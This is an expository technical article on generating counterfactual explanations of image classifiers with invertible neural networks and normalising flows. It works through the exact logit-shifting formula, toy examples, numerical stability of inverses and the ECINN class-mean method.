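# Counterfactual explanations of image classifiers from invertible neural networks

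## Background on counterfactual explanations and invertible networks

A counterfactual explanation of an image classifier is an altered copy of the input image, called the counterfactual image, that the classifier scores differently. For example, if a network labels a photograph of a face "no makeup", the explanation could be the same face with darker lips and eyes, which the network labels "makeup". Comparing the two pictures gives a person some idea of what the first label depended on.

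Invertible neural networks offer one way to make counterfactual images. They convert an image into a list of numbers, the feature vector, from which one can compute the original image exactly. Changing the vector so that the classifier's score changes, then running the network backwards, produces a counterfactual image. Researchers developed and tested the method mostly between 2019 and 2022.

### Counterfactual explanations

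Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations for people affected by automated decisions. In their standard example, a lender rejects an applicant who earns £30,000 and explains that the applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. In general, such an explanation states that a system returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned p′ if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. The ideal explanation changes the values as little as possible. Philosophers call this changed situation the "closest possible world", though Wachter and colleagues think that several nearby worlds will often help a person more than the single nearest one.

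Finding a counterfactual is a search problem. Keep the trained classifier f fixed, write x for the original input and y′ for the desired score, and look for the x′ that makes

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

as small as possible. The first term measures how far the new score is from the target, and d measures how far the new input has moved from the old one. One raises the weight λ and searches again until the score is close enough.

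The counterfactuals depend heavily on the choice of distance d. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the search produced race values such as 0.3 and −0.4, although the data record race as 0 or 1. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, one student's counterfactual had a grade average of −1.6. Another distance, which scaled each variable by its typical spread and favoured changing few variables, left the grade averages unchanged and changed the exam scores. For the black students it also changed race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race played no part,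 because each counterfactual reveals only some of the dependencies.

Counterfactual explanations don't need a model of what causes what. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for a mathematical theory of causation, uses "counterfactual" for a claim about what would have happened in the world had one thing been different, including the effects of that change. For example, an applicant with a higher income might have had larger savings too. A counterfactual explanation may hold the savings fixed, and it gives only the output the classifier would then have returned. Wachter and colleagues mention someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. The believer would not trust that person without the star sign, but this only describes how the believer judges people, not whether Capricorns are trustworthy.

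Likewise, a counterfactual image with makeup is not meant to show the photograph a camera would have taken had the woman put makeup on. Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), whose *ECINN* was one of the papers that brought invertible networks to this task, call the ambiguity of the name unfortunate but keep the name because everyone else in the field uses it.

### Why pixel gradients lead to adversarial perturbations

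A two-class classifier outputs a single raw score, the logit, which can be any real number. The function 1/(1 + e^(−logit)) converts it into the probability of one of the classes. A logit of 0 gives 50%, and a logit of 3 gives about 95%. The gradient of the logit gives, for each pixel value, how fast the logit rises as that value increases. The obvious way to look for a counterfactual image is therefore to repeatedly nudge every pixel value in the direction that moves the logit towards the target.

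The problem arises because an image has so many pixels that tiny changes to each can add up to a large change in the logit. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 values. Suppose, for illustration, that taking one value from black to full brightness would shift the logit by 0.01 on average. If every value moved by one step out of 255, in whichever direction raises the logit, nobody would notice the faint noise this added to the image. But the logit would rise by about 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or 5.9, which is enough to take a probability from 5% to 95%.

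Researchers call this an adversarial perturbation, a change that alters the classifier's output but is too small or too noise-like to mean anything to a person. The fast gradient sign method, a standard attack, takes exactly the step just described. Other attacks change only a few pixels, and Hvilshøj and colleagues cite one that flips the label by altering a single pixel.

Taken literally, Wachter's definition makes an adversarial perturbation an excellent counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues recognized this, writing that DeepFool, an algorithm that looks for the smallest change that flips an image's class, finds "a counterfactual by a different name". They suggested informally that the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real images, and concluded that it is at least as important for a counterfactual to come from a possible world as from a close one. An image with adversarial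 noise has the same fault as a student record with a race value of 0.3, but it is much harder to rule out because nobody can write down the permitted values for a photograph.

Researchers disagree about how closely counterfactual explanations resemble adversarial examples. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that the two are formally equivalent and differ only in meaning. They conclude that satisfactory explanations will need some way of interpreting a network's hidden layers. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, finds that the two do differ formally, in their relation to the true label and in how much distance from the original input each tolerates. For example, a network that labels a picture of a cat "dog" after noise is added has made a mistake, but the same label is correct if the picture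 has been redrawn until it shows a dog. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods from the two fields coincide and derive upper bounds on the distance between their solutions.

Most of the more recent work on images defines counterfactuals in a way that distinguishes them from adversarial examples. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) requires the change to be semantically meaningful and perceptible as well as minimal. An adversarial image often meets the criteria of validity (the class changes) and proximity (the image is close to the original) used in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), but not that of plausibility.

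A generative model, a network trained to produce new images like those in a training set, helps keep counterfactuals plausible. The method changes an internal code rather than the pixels, and the model generates the image from that code. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) applies a procedure with the form of an adversarial attack to such a code. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) combines the classifier's gradient with a diffusion model, which builds an image by removing noise step by step. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) searches the codes of large pretrained generators, which avoids training a new one for each dataset.

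Most image methods generate counterfactuals with a separate generative model, which puts a second network between the classifier and the viewer. If the lips darken in a counterfactual image of a face, the classifier's boundary may have required the change, or the generator may produce dark lips on any face with makeup. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) raises this objection and argues that the most realistic image is not necessarily the most informative one for auditing a classifier. It proposes transferring pixel values from similar images instead of using a generator. An invertible network keeps the generator but needs no second network, because the network that computes the classifier's features also generates images when run backwards. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) identifies this exact match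 between the two directions as the main advantage of invertible networks for counterfactual explanations.

### Why an ordinary classifier cannot run backwards

The usual image classifier is a convolutional network. It passes the picture through many layers of small filters and ends with a feature vector z, from which a linear classifier computes the logit:

logit = wᵀz + b

The classifier computes the logit by multiplying each feature by a weight, summing the products and adding a constant b. The feature vectors z with logit 0 form a flat boundary between the classes. The weight vector w is perpendicular to that boundary, and adding a multiple of w to z changes the logit by a known amount.

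Altering the feature vector is easy, but turning the altered vector back into an image is hard. Convolutional networks commonly contain max-pooling, which replaces a block of neighbouring values with the largest of them, so that (3, 1, 0, 2) and (3, 3, 3, 3) both become 3. They also contain ReLUs, which set every negative number to zero. Many images therefore share one feature vector, and a vector altered by hand may belong to many images or to none. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, point out that earlier attempts to recover images from hidden layers relied on learned or hand-made assumptions about what images look like, and gave only approximate results. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) turn codes into images but, as Kingma and Dhariwal (2018) note in *Glow*, they have no encoder to compute the code for an existing photograph.

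An invertible network φ closes both gaps by construction. It maps each image x to exactly one vector z = φ(x), of the same length as the image, and each vector comes from exactly one image φ⁻¹(z). The step from z to the logit still discards nearly all the information in z, as it must in any classifier. All the vectors on a plane parallel to the decision boundary share a logit, though each corresponds to a different image.

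### How an invertible network works

The basic component is the coupling layer, which Dinh, Krueger and Bengio (2014), in *NICE*, built as follows. Split the input into two parts, x₁ and x₂. Leave x₁ as it is, and add to x₂ something computed from x₁:

y₁ = x₁
y₂ = x₂ + m(x₁)

Subtracting m(y₁) recovers the input: x₁ = y₁ and x₂ = y₂ − m(y₁). The function m can be a neural network of any complexity, including one with ReLUs, because m itself never has to be inverted. The output still contains m's input, so the inverse can compute m again.

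With two numbers in place of an image, and squaring in place of m, this becomes a map that one can follow by hand:

φ(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, x₂ + x₁²)
φ⁻¹(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, z₂ − z₁²)

The point (1, −1) maps to (1, −1 + 1) = (1, 0), and the inverse maps (1, 0) back to (1, 0 − 1) = (1, −1). If the vector changes to (1, 2), exactly one point corresponds to it, (1, 1). A straight line in latent space, the space of the vectors z, can correspond to a curve in the space of images. For example, the line z₂ = 0 corresponds to the parabola x₂ = −x₁², so a linear classifier on z can separate images along a curve.

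Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*, let the layer stretch as well as shift. This is the affine coupling layer, here forwards and then backwards, with ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry:

y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₂ ⊙ exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁)
x₁ = y₁, x₂ = (y₂ − t(y₁)) ⊙ exp(−s(y₁))

If exp(s) is 2 and the shift t is 3 for some x₁, an entry of 5 becomes 2 · 5 + 3 = 13, and the inverse recovers (13 − 3)/2 = 5. The exponential is never zero, so the division always works. Like m, s and t can be arbitrary networks. The toy map has s = 0 and t(x₁) = x₁².

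A coupling layer leaves part of its input unchanged, so the next layer has to change that part. Dinh and colleagues found in 2014 that every value can influence every other only after at least three layers. Kingma and Dhariwal added a learned mixing step, the invertible 1×1 convolution, between the coupling layers. Each position in an image has several values, called channels. A colour photograph has three, and the deeper layers have more. The convolution multiplies the c channel values at every position by the same c × c matrix W, and multiplying by W⁻¹ undoes this. Reordering the channels is a special case. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, networks with the learned matrix fitted the data better than networks that reversed the channel order or used a fixed random order, but took about 7% longer to run.

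Classifiers also shrink the picture as it passes through, usually by discarding values. The 2016 network of Dinh and colleagues instead rearranges the values, turning each 2 × 2 block of positions into one position with four times as many channels. A 4 × 4 picture with one channel becomes a 2 × 2 picture with four channels, and both hold sixteen values. Jacobsen and colleagues used this kind of downsampling to replace the remaining many-to-one parts of RevNet, an existing classifier design.

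Their fully invertible network, which carries the same 150,528 values from layer to layer, kept all the information with little loss of accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, it misclassified 26.7% of the images, against 25.2% for a RevNet of about the same size and 24.7% for a ResNet, the standard non-invertible design. A wider version matched the ResNet's error rate, but it needed 181 million parameters, compared with the ResNet's 26 million, and it pads its input with zeros. Because of the padding, every image has its own vector but some vectors have no image, which is a problem for anyone who wants to make new vectors and invert them. Both versions also average the features over the picture and apply a ReLU just before the linear classifier, so they can be inverted exactly only from the features before these steps. Sixt and colleagues avoid this by applying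 the linear classifier directly to z.

### Density and the normalising flow

Researchers first built these networks to generate images, with no classifier in view. Adjust an invertible network until the vectors of the training images follow a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian centred on zero. One can then draw random vectors from the Gaussian, run the network backwards and obtain new images. A network trained in this way is a normalising flow. It also gives every image a density, a measure of how typical the image is under the model, through the change-of-variables formula:

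log p_X(x) = log p_Z(φ(x)) + log |det ∂φ/∂x|

The first term is the log-density of the vector φ(x) under the Gaussian, which is highest at the centre. In the second term, ∂φ/∂x is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each entry of z changes with each pixel value. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which φ expands or shrinks a small volume around x. Without this term, training could reach a high score by squeezing all images together at the centre of the Gaussian, whatever they showed. The term lowers the score when φ shrinks volumes. For example, a map that halves each of D values shrinks volumes by a factor of 2 to the power D, which lowers the score by D · log 2.

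The Jacobian of the toy map has rows (1, 0) and (2x₁, 1) and determinant 1, so the second term is zero everywhere. The map sends the point (1, −1) to the vector (1, 0), so the density at that point is e^(−1/2)/(2π), about 0.097. It sends the point (1, 1) to the vector (1, 2), which gives a density of e^(−5/2)/(2π), about 0.013. The two points are equally far from the origin, but under this flow the density at the first is about seven times as high.

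For an image with 150,528 values, the Jacobian has 150,528 rows and columns, so computing its determinant directly is infeasible. Coupling layers avoid this problem because their Jacobians are triangular, which makes the determinant the product of the diagonal entries. For an affine coupling layer, the logarithm of the determinant is the sum of the entries of s. The logarithm for the whole network is the sum over its layers, and rearranging values adds nothing to it.

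An invertible network need not be a normalising flow, because its architecture makes it invertible but only training makes it a density model. Jacobsen and colleagues trained theirs only to classify. Any altered vector still yields an image, but the training did not encourage the network to give real images high density, so the image may be unrecognisable. They also found the inversion ill-conditioned. Unaltered vectors can be inverted with little rounding error, but around a given image the network shrinks many directions to almost nothing, and if it multiplies a direction by 0.001, its inverse multiplies that direction by 1,000. A small step in latent space can therefore change the pixels drastically. Where the network stretches a direction instead, a sizeable step in z changes the image too little to see, which again produces an adversarial perturbation.

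Sixt and colleagues trained their network both to classify images correctly and to assign high density to the training images, using a generative loss for the second objective. Hvilshøj and colleagues also worked with networks trained for both, and they report that better classification tends to go with worse generated images.

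## Moving the classifier's score by an exact amount

With an invertible network, one can choose a counterfactual image's score in advance and reach it in a single step. This requires only the linear classifier's weight vector and one run of the network in each direction.

### The step along the weight vector

Let x be an image, z = φ(x) its feature vector and wᵀz + b its logit. Add α times the weight vector to z, where the step size α can be any number, and run the network backwards:

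x′ = φ⁻¹(z + αw)

To find the score of x′, give it to the classifier like any other image. The network computes φ(x′), and because φ undoes φ⁻¹, the result is z + αw again. The linear classifier then returns

wᵀ(z + αw) + b = (wᵀz + b) + α · wᵀw

The product wᵀw is the sum of the squared weights, written ‖w‖². The logit therefore rises by exactly α‖w‖², or falls if α is negative. This holds for every image and any step size.

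The argument depends on the classifier recovering the vector z + αw from the image. If a separate generator had produced the image, the classifier might compute a somewhat different vector from it, and the score would then differ from the target.

To reach a chosen logit t, solve for the step size:

α = (t − (wᵀz + b)) / ‖w‖²

A target probability p corresponds to the target logit t = log(p/(1 − p)). Setting t = 0 puts the vector on the decision boundary and gives α = −(wᵀz + b)/‖w‖². The image at that point is a tipping-point counterfactual, for which both classes are equally probable. A longer step, for instance to p = 95%, gives a convincing counterfactual.

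Adding αd to z, for any direction d, changes the logit by α · wᵀd. Hvilshøj and colleagues use the difference between class averages as d, instead of w. If wᵀd is zero, the logit stays the same and the altered image is called an isofactual.

The toy map φ(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, x₂ + x₁²) illustrates the procedure. Let w = (1, 2) and b = −3. The map sends the point (1, −1) to the vector (1, 0), so its logit is 1 · 1 + 2 · 0 − 3 = −2. Since ‖w‖² = 1 + 4 = 5, reaching the boundary requires α = 2/5 = 0.4. The new vector is (1, 0) + 0.4 · (1, 2) = (1.4, 0.8), and the inverse maps it to the point (1.4, 0.8 − 1.4²) = (1.4, −1.16). Doubling α to 0.8 would raise the logit by 4 instead of 2.

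| α | Vector z + αw | Point φ⁻¹(z + αw) | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | −2 | 12% |
| 0.4 | (1.4, 0.8) | (1.4, −1.16) | 0 | 50% |
| 0.8 | (1.8, 1.6) | (1.8, −1.64) | 2 | 88% |

The three vectors lie on a straight line, but the three points lie on the parabola x₂ = −1 − (x₁ − 1)².

Following the logit's gradient with respect to the input values instead gives only an approximate result. At (1, −1) this gradient is (5, 2). If the logit kept rising at that rate, adding 2/29 of the gradient to the input would bring it to 0. But the gradient changes along the way, so the logit at the new point, about (1.345, −0.862), is 0.24. A search has to correct such errors by evaluating the classifier again. Hvilshøj and colleagues say that some competing methods need a thousand evaluations or more, whereas their own formula takes as long as two. A step along w takes the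 same time, one pass forwards and one backwards.

### More than two classes

A classifier with several classes has a weight vector w_k and a constant b_k for each class k, and the class with the highest logit is the most probable. Classes i and j are equally probable where

(w_i − w_j)ᵀz + (b_i − b_j) = 0

The boundary between classes i and j is flat in latent space, and w_i − w_j is perpendicular to it. Adding α(w_i − w_j) to the latent vector z raises the logit of class i relative to that of class j by exactly α‖w_i − w_j‖².

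The formula controls only the gap between the logits of those two classes, so a third class may have a higher logit than both. Suppose that w₁ = (2, 0), w₂ = (0, 2) and w₃ = (1.5, 1.5), and that all the constants are zero. The vector (2, 0) has the logits 4, 0 and 3, so the classifier assigns it to class 1. Half a step along w₂ − w₁ = (−2, 2) leads to (1, 1), where classes 1 and 2 both have a logit of 2. But class 3 has a logit of 3, so the classifier assigns the new vector to class 3. One can detect this before inverting the new vector by computing all its logits.

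### Projection onto the boundary

Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Explanation and Feature Importance for Invertible Networks*, describe an image classifier as an invertible map followed by a linear layer, and use the linear layer's boundary to explain the classifier's decisions. They project an image's feature vector onto the boundary by moving it along the weight vector, then run the network backwards from that point to get the tipping-point counterfactual, x_p. They define the explanation as x − x_p, the difference between the original image and the counterfactual.

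The network consists of additive coupling layers that also swap the two halves of their input. It shrinks the picture with a wavelet transform, which converts each channel into four channels of half the height and width and can be undone exactly. At the end, it averages each channel over all positions and applies a linear layer to the averages.

Zhuang and colleagues invert from the features before averaging, because averaging discards information. Averaging is a linear operation, so they count it as part of the linear classifier. This would not work for the network of Jacobsen and colleagues, which also applies a ReLU at that point.

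However, averaging forces the weight vector to have the same entry at every position within a channel. If a channel has N positions and the linear layer multiplies the channel's average by a, each value in the channel is multiplied by a/N in the logit, so that entry is a/N. For example, if two channels have four positions each and the linear layer multiplies their averages by 4 and −8, the weight vector consists of four 1s and four −2s, and ‖w‖² = 4 · 1 + 4 · 4 = 20. A step with α = 0.1 then adds 0.1 to every value in the first channel, subtracts 0.2 from every value in the second, and raises the logit by α‖w‖² = 2.

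A step along such a weight vector shifts all positions in a channel by the same amount, so it cannot target one part of the image. If the counterfactual image still changes mainly in one place, the inverse network has turned the uniform shift into a local change, because the shift's effect depends on the values already there.

Zhuang and colleagues also assign an importance to each input value. For a linear classifier that reads the input directly, the logit is the sum of the terms w_i(x_i − x_p,i), and they take the size of each term as the importance of input i. For a network, they replace w with the gradient of the logit f at the boundary point:

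importance = |∇f(x_p) ⊙ (x − x_p)|

This is a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the network as linear near x_p. In the toy example, x − x_p is (−0.4, 0.16) and the gradient at (1.4, −1.16) is (6.6, 2), so the importances are 2.64 and 0.32. The signed terms, −2.64 and 0.32, add up to −2.32, but the logit is −2. So the importance scores are approximate even though the step to the boundary is exact.

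### What Zhuang and colleagues tested

One test used the standard two moons data, which are points in the plane from two interleaving half circles. The boundary is a straight line in latent space that corresponds to a curve among the input points. With 1% of the training data, the curve fitted the half circles poorly. With all of the data, it followed their shape, and the gap between the classes in latent space was wider. Another test used artificial data with ten input variables, only three of which carried information about the class. The importance scores correctly identified those three, as did the scores from a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

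Zhuang and colleagues then trained a convolutional version on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and it classified over 99% of the test images correctly. For each example, they moved the image to the boundary between its two most probable classes. When an 8 moved towards 3, its left half faded, and when a 7 moved towards 2, a line appeared at the bottom. Both changes make sense to a person, and the network produced them without searching the dataset for a similar digit. But they showed only four examples, two for each pair of digits, and did not measure how often the changes were this clear.

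The same group also tried the method on data where nobody can judge the result by eye. Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues (2019), in *Invertible Network for Classification and Biomarker Selection for ASD*, used brain scans of 530 people with autism spectrum disorder and 505 people without it. Each input contained the correlations in activity between all 19,900 pairs of 200 brain regions. The network classified 71% of the people correctly, compared with 70% for an earlier neural network. The importance formula differed slightly because it used the gradient at the input x instead of at x_p. In the toy example, this would lower the first importance from 2.64 to 2.0.

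They selected the 10% of correlations with the highest average importance and used them to predict autism severity scores. The errors were slightly smaller than with all 19,900 correlations, for example 11.70 instead of 11.95 for communication. But they averaged the importance over the entire dataset, so the people they tested the predictions on seem to have influenced which correlations they selected. This may have made the result look better than it was.

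They also report that x − x_p separated the two groups on correlations whose original values overlapped almost completely. This has to happen for a linear classifier, because x − x_p equals the logit times w/‖w‖², and every entry therefore changes sign with the predicted class, even if its weight is tiny. The separation follows from the classifier's predictions, so it gives no further evidence that a correlation differs between people with and without autism.

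### A network trained to classify and to generate

Zhuang and colleagues trained their network only for classification. Sixt and colleagues used the same step along w in a much larger network that they also trained as a normalising flow. Their images were computer renderings of two imaginary block-built animals that differ mainly in the position of their legs.

The network follows the design of Glow, the flow by Kingma and Dhariwal. It has seven blocks, each with 32 flow steps. A flow step rescales and shifts each channel, mixes the channels with an invertible 1×1 convolution and applies an affine coupling layer. At the end of a block, the network downsamples by rearranging values, then sets half of the channels aside. Altogether it has 687 layers and 261 million parameters.

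Sixt and colleagues call the operation that sets channels aside "fade-out". Later layers don't process these channels, so the image cannot be rebuilt from the feature vector alone. To compute a counterfactual, they store these channels for the original image and put them back at the matching points of the backward pass. In the formula, the full vector includes the stored values, and w is zero for them. The guarantee about the logit still holds, and the counterfactual keeps everything the stored channels encode about the original.

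The linear classifier reads the output of layer 641, not of the last layer. Call the first 641 layers φ and the remaining 46 layers μ. Training minimises

L_un(μ(φ(x))) + β · L_sup(wᵀφ(x) + b, y)

Here y is the correct class. L_sup is the classification loss, a cross-entropy that is large when the classifier gives the correct class a low probability. L_un is the generative loss, and β sets the balance between the two. L_sup affects only φ, w and b, while L_un affects all 687 layers.

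The generative loss pushes the output of μ towards a Gaussian distribution, but the classifier works on the output of φ, before μ is applied. The vectors z therefore don't need to follow a Gaussian distribution, as long as the last 46 layers can turn them into one.

The trained network classified 96.7% of the test images correctly. Sixt and colleagues displayed the counterfactuals in rows and chose each step size α to give the picture a specific score. Because the logit is linear in α, they could line up pictures from different rows by score. A method that only searches until the label flips would not allow this.

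### An exact score can come with a meaningless change

The derivation requires only that φ has an inverse and that the classifier is linear in z. It therefore also applies to a network with random weights, whose counterfactuals would not look like anything recognizable.

The formula also allows adversarial perturbations where φ stretches distances. With φ(x) = 1000x in place of the toy map and the same w and b, a point with a logit of −2 still needs α = 0.4 to reach the boundary, but it moves by only (0.0004, 0.0008). The formula does not prevent irrelevant changes either. In the network of Sixt and colleagues, the background colour changed slightly along w, even though it was unrelated to the class in the training data.

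The saved picture also has only approximately the intended score, because saving changes the values that the inverse returns. Any values darker than black or brighter than white are clipped, and the rest are rounded to the 256 levels that ordinary image files allow.

### When the inverse fails numerically

The derivation assumes that φ⁻¹ undoes φ exactly, but computers round the numbers they store. Zhuang and colleagues measured the resulting error in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. They computed an image's features and inverted them. The result was a distance of about 10⁻⁶ from the original image, so rounding was not a problem for that network.

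Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, found that other common designs can fail completely. Suppose that rounding adds a small error δ to the feature vector and that the backward pass adds a further error δ₂. The reconstructed image x̂ then satisfies

‖x − x̂‖ ≤ Lip(φ⁻¹) · ‖δ‖ + ‖δ₂‖

Lip(φ⁻¹) is the Lipschitz constant of the inverse, the largest factor by which it can increase the distance between two vectors. The inverse also amplifies rounding error in any direction it stretches.

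Their smallest example is an affine coupling layer that multiplies x₂ by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789. After eight such layers, two inputs that differed by 1 differ by only 10⁻⁸. The eight layers are still mathematically invertible, but neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near their output values are about 1.5 · 10⁻⁸ apart, so rounding can make the two outputs identical.

Additive coupling layers are safer because they never multiply. Behrmann and colleagues prove that such a layer and its inverse each have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 + Lip(m), where m is the function that computes the shift. The toy map shifts by x₁², whose slope is at most 4 in magnitude for x₁ between −2 and 2, so its inverse magnifies an error at most fivefold in that range. Affine layers have no bound that holds over all inputs, because their scaling factor depends on the input and can come arbitrarily close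 to zero. The stability of additive layers helps explain the good result of Zhuang and colleagues, who used them.

Behrmann and colleagues also trained Glow-like classifiers on CIFAR-10, with and without a small amount of generative loss. The last column of the table gives the factor for the direction that the network shrinks most.

| Coupling layers | Generative loss | Test accuracy | Reconstruction error | Strongest shrinkage |
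|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | No | 89.73% | 0.043 | 0.061 |
| Additive | Yes | 89.52% | 0.00099 | 0.039 |
| Affine | No | 89.07% | Infinite | 1.9 · 10⁻¹² |
| Affine | Yes | 89.71% | 0.0013 | 0.035 |

The affine network without generative loss classified almost as well as the others, so its accuracy did not reveal that its inverse had failed. Even the additive network without generative loss had a much larger error than the 10⁻⁶ for Zhuang and colleagues' network, although these two networks differ in too many ways to compare directly.

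The generative loss helps because it contains the logarithm of the Jacobian's determinant, which is the sum of the logarithms of all the stretching and shrinking factors. A factor of 10⁻¹² adds about 27.6 to the loss, so training discourages such small factors. The Gaussian term keeps the feature vectors from growing very large. But giving the generative loss too much weight harms classification. Using a weight of 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻⁵ reduced the affine network's accuracy to 83.28%.

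Sixt and colleagues' network has affine coupling layers and 1×1 convolutions, the combination that failed in the third row, but they trained it with the generative loss. It is probably closer to the fourth row, although they don't report a reconstruction error in their description of the architecture.

Training with the generative loss stabilises the inverse only around the training images. Behrmann and colleagues tested a Glow network trained on CIFAR-10. Its reconstruction error was 0.000063 on CIFAR-10 images and just as low on photographs of house numbers, but it was infinite for 25% of images of places, 37% of images of textures and every image of random noise. Residual Flow, a design that limits the Lipschitz constant of every layer, never had an infinite error, but its error on CIFAR-10 was larger, at 0.029.

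Failures can also occur very close to real images. Behrmann and colleagues tested a flow trained on photographs of faces by searching among changes to the images that were smaller than the rounding of the pixel values. They found altered images that looked the same as the originals but that the flow could not reconstruct.

This is a problem for counterfactuals, because z + αw doesn't correspond to any training image. A network that reconstructs real photographs accurately may still invert such a vector inaccurately. A closer test is to draw random vectors from the Gaussian and invert them. When Behrmann and colleagues did this with an affine flow partway through training on faces, several of the generated images contained pixels with no valid value.

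Running the finished counterfactual through the classifier again may not reveal damage to the image. The inverse magnifies numerical errors most in the directions that φ shrinks most. The forward pass shrinks these errors again before the logit is computed, so the logit can be correct even when part of the image is wrong. Repeating the inversion with 64-bit numbers and comparing the two images would expose the damage.

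### Numerical invertibility in recent flows

Researchers were still working around these failures in 2025 and 2026. *On Uniformly Scaling Flows* (2025) reports that training runs failed when a network combined affine coupling layers with general learned linear maps, because the determinants exploded in places. Limiting the scaling factors did not fully solve the problem. The failures did not occur when the linear maps had a determinant of one or in flows that scale volumes by the same factor everywhere.

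Ruscio, Hitge and colleagues (2026) explain in *Normalizing Flow Maps* that the best recent image flows train on images with added noise, partly to keep the inverse numerically stable. These flows generate slightly noisy images, which a further step cleans. This step is not part of the invertible map, so a counterfactual image from such a flow would lose its exact score when cleaned. Ruscio and colleagues propose flows that don't need the cleaning step, but one version could still lose invertibility in practice. They restored it by adding noise that they gradually reduced during training, and by using 64-bit numbers to generate images.

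*FALCON* (2025) accepts an approximate inverse. Its flow is trained to be invertible rather than built that way, and mapping an input through it and back left errors of about 10⁻². Training a second network to run the flow in reverse reduced the error to about 10⁻⁴, which is typical of flows that are invertible by design. For counterfactuals, this fix would require a second network, which invertible classifiers were meant to avoid.

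Speed is another reason to approximate. Many recent flows are autoregressive: they compute each part of the image from the parts before it, which makes one direction slow. *Accelerating Inference of Discrete Autoregressive Normalizing Flows by Selective Jacobi Decoding* (2025) speeds this up by estimating many parts at once and refining the estimates. On CIFAR-10 the mean squared reconstruction error was 0.00636, or about 0.08 for a typical pixel value, which the paper describes as virtually negligible. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is common, 0.08 is about ten of the 255 brightness steps. An error that large may be acceptable in a generated picture, but it could move the classifier's score well away from its target, since an adversarial perturbation can flip a label by changing each value by only one step.

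## Stepping between class means

ECINN, short for Efficient Counterfactuals from Invertible Neural Networks, uses class means to set the direction of the step, because it has no linear classifier on the feature vector to supply a weight vector. Hvilshøj and colleagues train the network to cluster the feature vectors of each class around a separate centre, and they assign an image to the class with the nearest centre. To turn a frowning face into a smiling one, they move its feature vector in the direction from the average vector for frowning faces to the average vector for smiling faces.

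### One Gaussian for each class

An ordinary normalising flow has a single Gaussian in latent space, whereas ECINN's has one for each class. The Gaussian for class y has the mean μ_y and a variance of 1 in every direction. With z = φ(x), the change-of-variables formula gives the density of an image x among the images of class y:

log p_X(x | y) = −½‖z − μ_y‖² + log |det ∂φ/∂x| + constant

Classification needs the reverse, the probability of the class given the image. If the K classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

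P(y | x) = p_X(x | y) / (p_X(x | 1) + … + p_X(x | K))

The determinant depends on the image but not on the class, because all the classes share one network. It therefore multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator, and cancels. Suppose that there are two classes, that a vector has density 0.03 under one Gaussian and 0.01 under the other, and that the determinant is 5. The image's densities are then 0.15 and 0.05, but the first class has a probability of 75% with or without the factor of 5. What remains is

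P(y | x) = exp(−½‖z − μ_y‖²) / Σ_k exp(−½‖z − μ_k‖²)

so the class with the nearest mean is the most probable. Training needs the determinant, but classifying an image or computing its counterfactual does not.

Choosing the nearest mean amounts to using a linear classifier. For an original class p and a target class q, the difference between the log-probabilities is

log P(q | x) − log P(p | x) = ½‖z − μ_p‖² − ½‖z − μ_q‖² = wᵀz + b

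with w = μ_q − μ_p and b = −½(μ_p + μ_q)ᵀw. Both squared distances contain ‖z‖², which drops out and leaves an expression linear in z. The boundary between p and q is therefore flat. It is perpendicular to the line from μ_p to μ_q and crosses it halfway.

This depends on the Gaussians having the same variance. If one were wider, ‖z‖² would not cancel and the boundary would curve. Unequal class frequencies matter less, since they only add a constant to the logit. In the experiments on faces, each class made up at least 45% of the photographs, so this constant could be at most log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

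### The direction between the averages

The vector w would be an obvious direction for the step, but Hvilshøj and colleagues take theirs from the data. They run the training images through the finished network, group them by the class the network predicts, and average the feature vectors in each group. Writing μ̄_p and μ̄_q for two of these averages, they use the difference

Δ = μ̄_q − μ̄_p

and compute the counterfactual image as

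x′ = φ⁻¹(φ(x) + αΔ)

The means μ_p and μ_q are part of the model, while μ̄_p and μ̄_q are averages of the images' vectors. Δ equals w if each average equals its class mean, or if both averages differ from their class means by the same vector. Neither condition may hold if the flow fits the data imperfectly.

Even a perfect flow would give slightly different averages, because grouping by prediction cuts each Gaussian off at the boundary. For two equally common classes on a line with means −1 and 1, the vectors predicted to be in the second class are those above zero, and their average is 1.17 instead of 1. With means at −2 and 2, where the classes hardly overlap, the average is 2.02. In both cases Δ is a little longer than w but points in the same direction. With three or more classes, the other boundaries can cut off one side of a group more than another, which can also change the direction.

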